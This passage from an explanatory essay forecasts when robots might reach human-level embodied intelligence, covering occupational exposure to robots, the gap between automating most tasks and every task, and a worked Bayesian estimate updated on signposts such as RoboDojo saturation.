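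This division is imperfect, because researchers surveyed in 2016 were also too optimistic about robot skills such as folding laundry. But they were forecasting robots that learned each task separately. A robot run by a general model gets better at planning and correcting mistakes whenever the model does, so the recent AI record is the better guide to those abilities.

The robotics record still applies to safety approval, supply chains and customers. Todd suggests that if AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in 6 to 18. Applying the same rule to executives' promises of driverless cars would have given dates that were far too early. Neither the AI record nor the robotics record is a safe guide to precise contact between a gripper and an object, and forecasters should be least certain about this.

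### Most tasks and every task

A forecaster also has to decide how much of a job robots must be able to do. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, October 2026) ranks jobs by how closely they match what robots are expected to become good at. The study lists 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, and uses a language model to rate how strongly each one relates to 52 human abilities in the American government's database of occupations. A job's score is the average of these ratings over the abilities it uses, weighted by how important each ability is and how much of it the job needs.

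In a ranking of 774 occupations by exposure to robots, pile-driver operators came first, sewing-machine operators second, lorry drivers seventh, airline pilots fourteenth and foreign-language lecturers last. The ranking is almost the reverse of the one for exposure to AI software. Jobs with lower pay and lower educational requirements are more exposed to robots.

About 18% of American workers are in highly exposed industries, meaning those that score well above average. This is not a forecast of the share of jobs robots will take. Sartor and colleagues describe the scores as an upper bound because the scores leave out cost, safety rules and whether any robot can do the work yet.

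Averaging also hides missing skills. Suppose one job depends equally on two abilities that score 12 and 2, while another depends equally on two that each score 7. Both jobs average 7, but a robot without the low-scoring ability can't do the first job. For the same reason, removing touch from the list of capabilities barely changes the ranking, even though a robot may be unable to do a particular task without it.

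The difference between most tasks and every task can amount to years. Suppose robots can do half of all physical tasks in 2030, the odds that they can do any given task double every year after that, and each job consists of 20 unrelated tasks. These numbers are invented to show the effect:

| Milestone | Share of tasks robots need to be able to do | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 2030 |
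| Every task in half of all jobs | 96.6% | late 2034 |
| Every task in nine out of ten jobs | 99.5% | mid-2037 |

Real tasks are related, so a robot that learns one will often be able to do others, which would shorten the gap. But the last few tasks may be unusually hard, which would lengthen it. In the AI Impacts surveys, the gap between forecasts for every task and forecasts for every occupation was much larger, although both milestones required complete automation.

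Binder thinks the last few tasks matter less than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to that one task. This is plausible in a large factory, where a few people can serve hundreds of robots. The arrangement works badly in private homes, because a person who travels to each house to do the twentieth task costs nearly as much as a cleaner. Robots could therefore transform manufacturing well before they meet the definition of human-level embodied intelligence.

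### A worked estimate

A forecaster who can't choose between the approaches can give each some weight. The example below estimates the chance that somebody will have built a robot system with human-level embodied intelligence by the end of 2035, whether or not such robots are common by then. All the inputs are illustrative.

In the slow model, robots develop much as they have in the past, and precise contact stays difficult. It gives a 15% chance. In the fast model, general AI keeps making robots more skilled and also speeds up robot research. It gives a 70% chance. With equal weight on each, the estimate is

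0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 70% = 42.5%.

A signpost is an event that would be more likely under one model than the other. Suppose the chance that RoboDojo saturates by September 2027 is 0.9 under the fast model and 0.4 under the slow one. If it does saturate, Bayes' rule gives the fast model a new weight of

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 69%.

The estimate then rises to

0.69 × 70% + 0.31 × 15% ≈ 53%.

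If RoboDojo doesn't saturate in time, the fast model's weight falls to 14% and the estimate to about 23%. The initial weights matter at least as much as the signpost:

| Initial weight on the fast model | Estimate now | If RoboDojo saturates | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 26% | 16% |
| 25% | 29% | 39% | 18% |
| 50% | 43% | 53% | 23% |
| 75% | 56% | 63% | 33% |
| 90% | 65% | 67% | 48% |

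A sceptical forecaster can still think human-level robots by 2035 are unlikely even after RoboDojo saturates. Signposts only change the weights on the models, so they cannot move the estimate below 15% or above 70%. A forecaster who thinks the probability lies outside that range has to change the models themselves.

The October results also make RoboDojo a weaker signpost. If even a sceptic now gives saturation a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.4, saturation by the target date would raise the estimate only from 42.5% to about 46%. Missing the date would be more informative, lowering the estimate to about 29%.

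Tests on real robots would separate the two models better. Suppose an independent tester put a robot in twenty unfamiliar homes before the end of 2028 and gave it chores nobody had trained it to do. If the robot's chance of reaching a 95% success rate is 0.6 under the fast model and 0.1 under the slow one, reaching that rate would raise the estimate from 42.5% to 62%, and failing to reach it by the deadline would lower the estimate to 32%.

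Progress on alignment failures would also be informative, because extra turns don't currently fix them. If a general model learned to recover from most of them on real robot arms, one of the slow model's main premises would no longer hold. The AI Futures Project's forecast can be checked sooner. If AI research hasn't sped up much further by the end of 2027, the fast model should be given less weight, even if robots have improved in the meantime.
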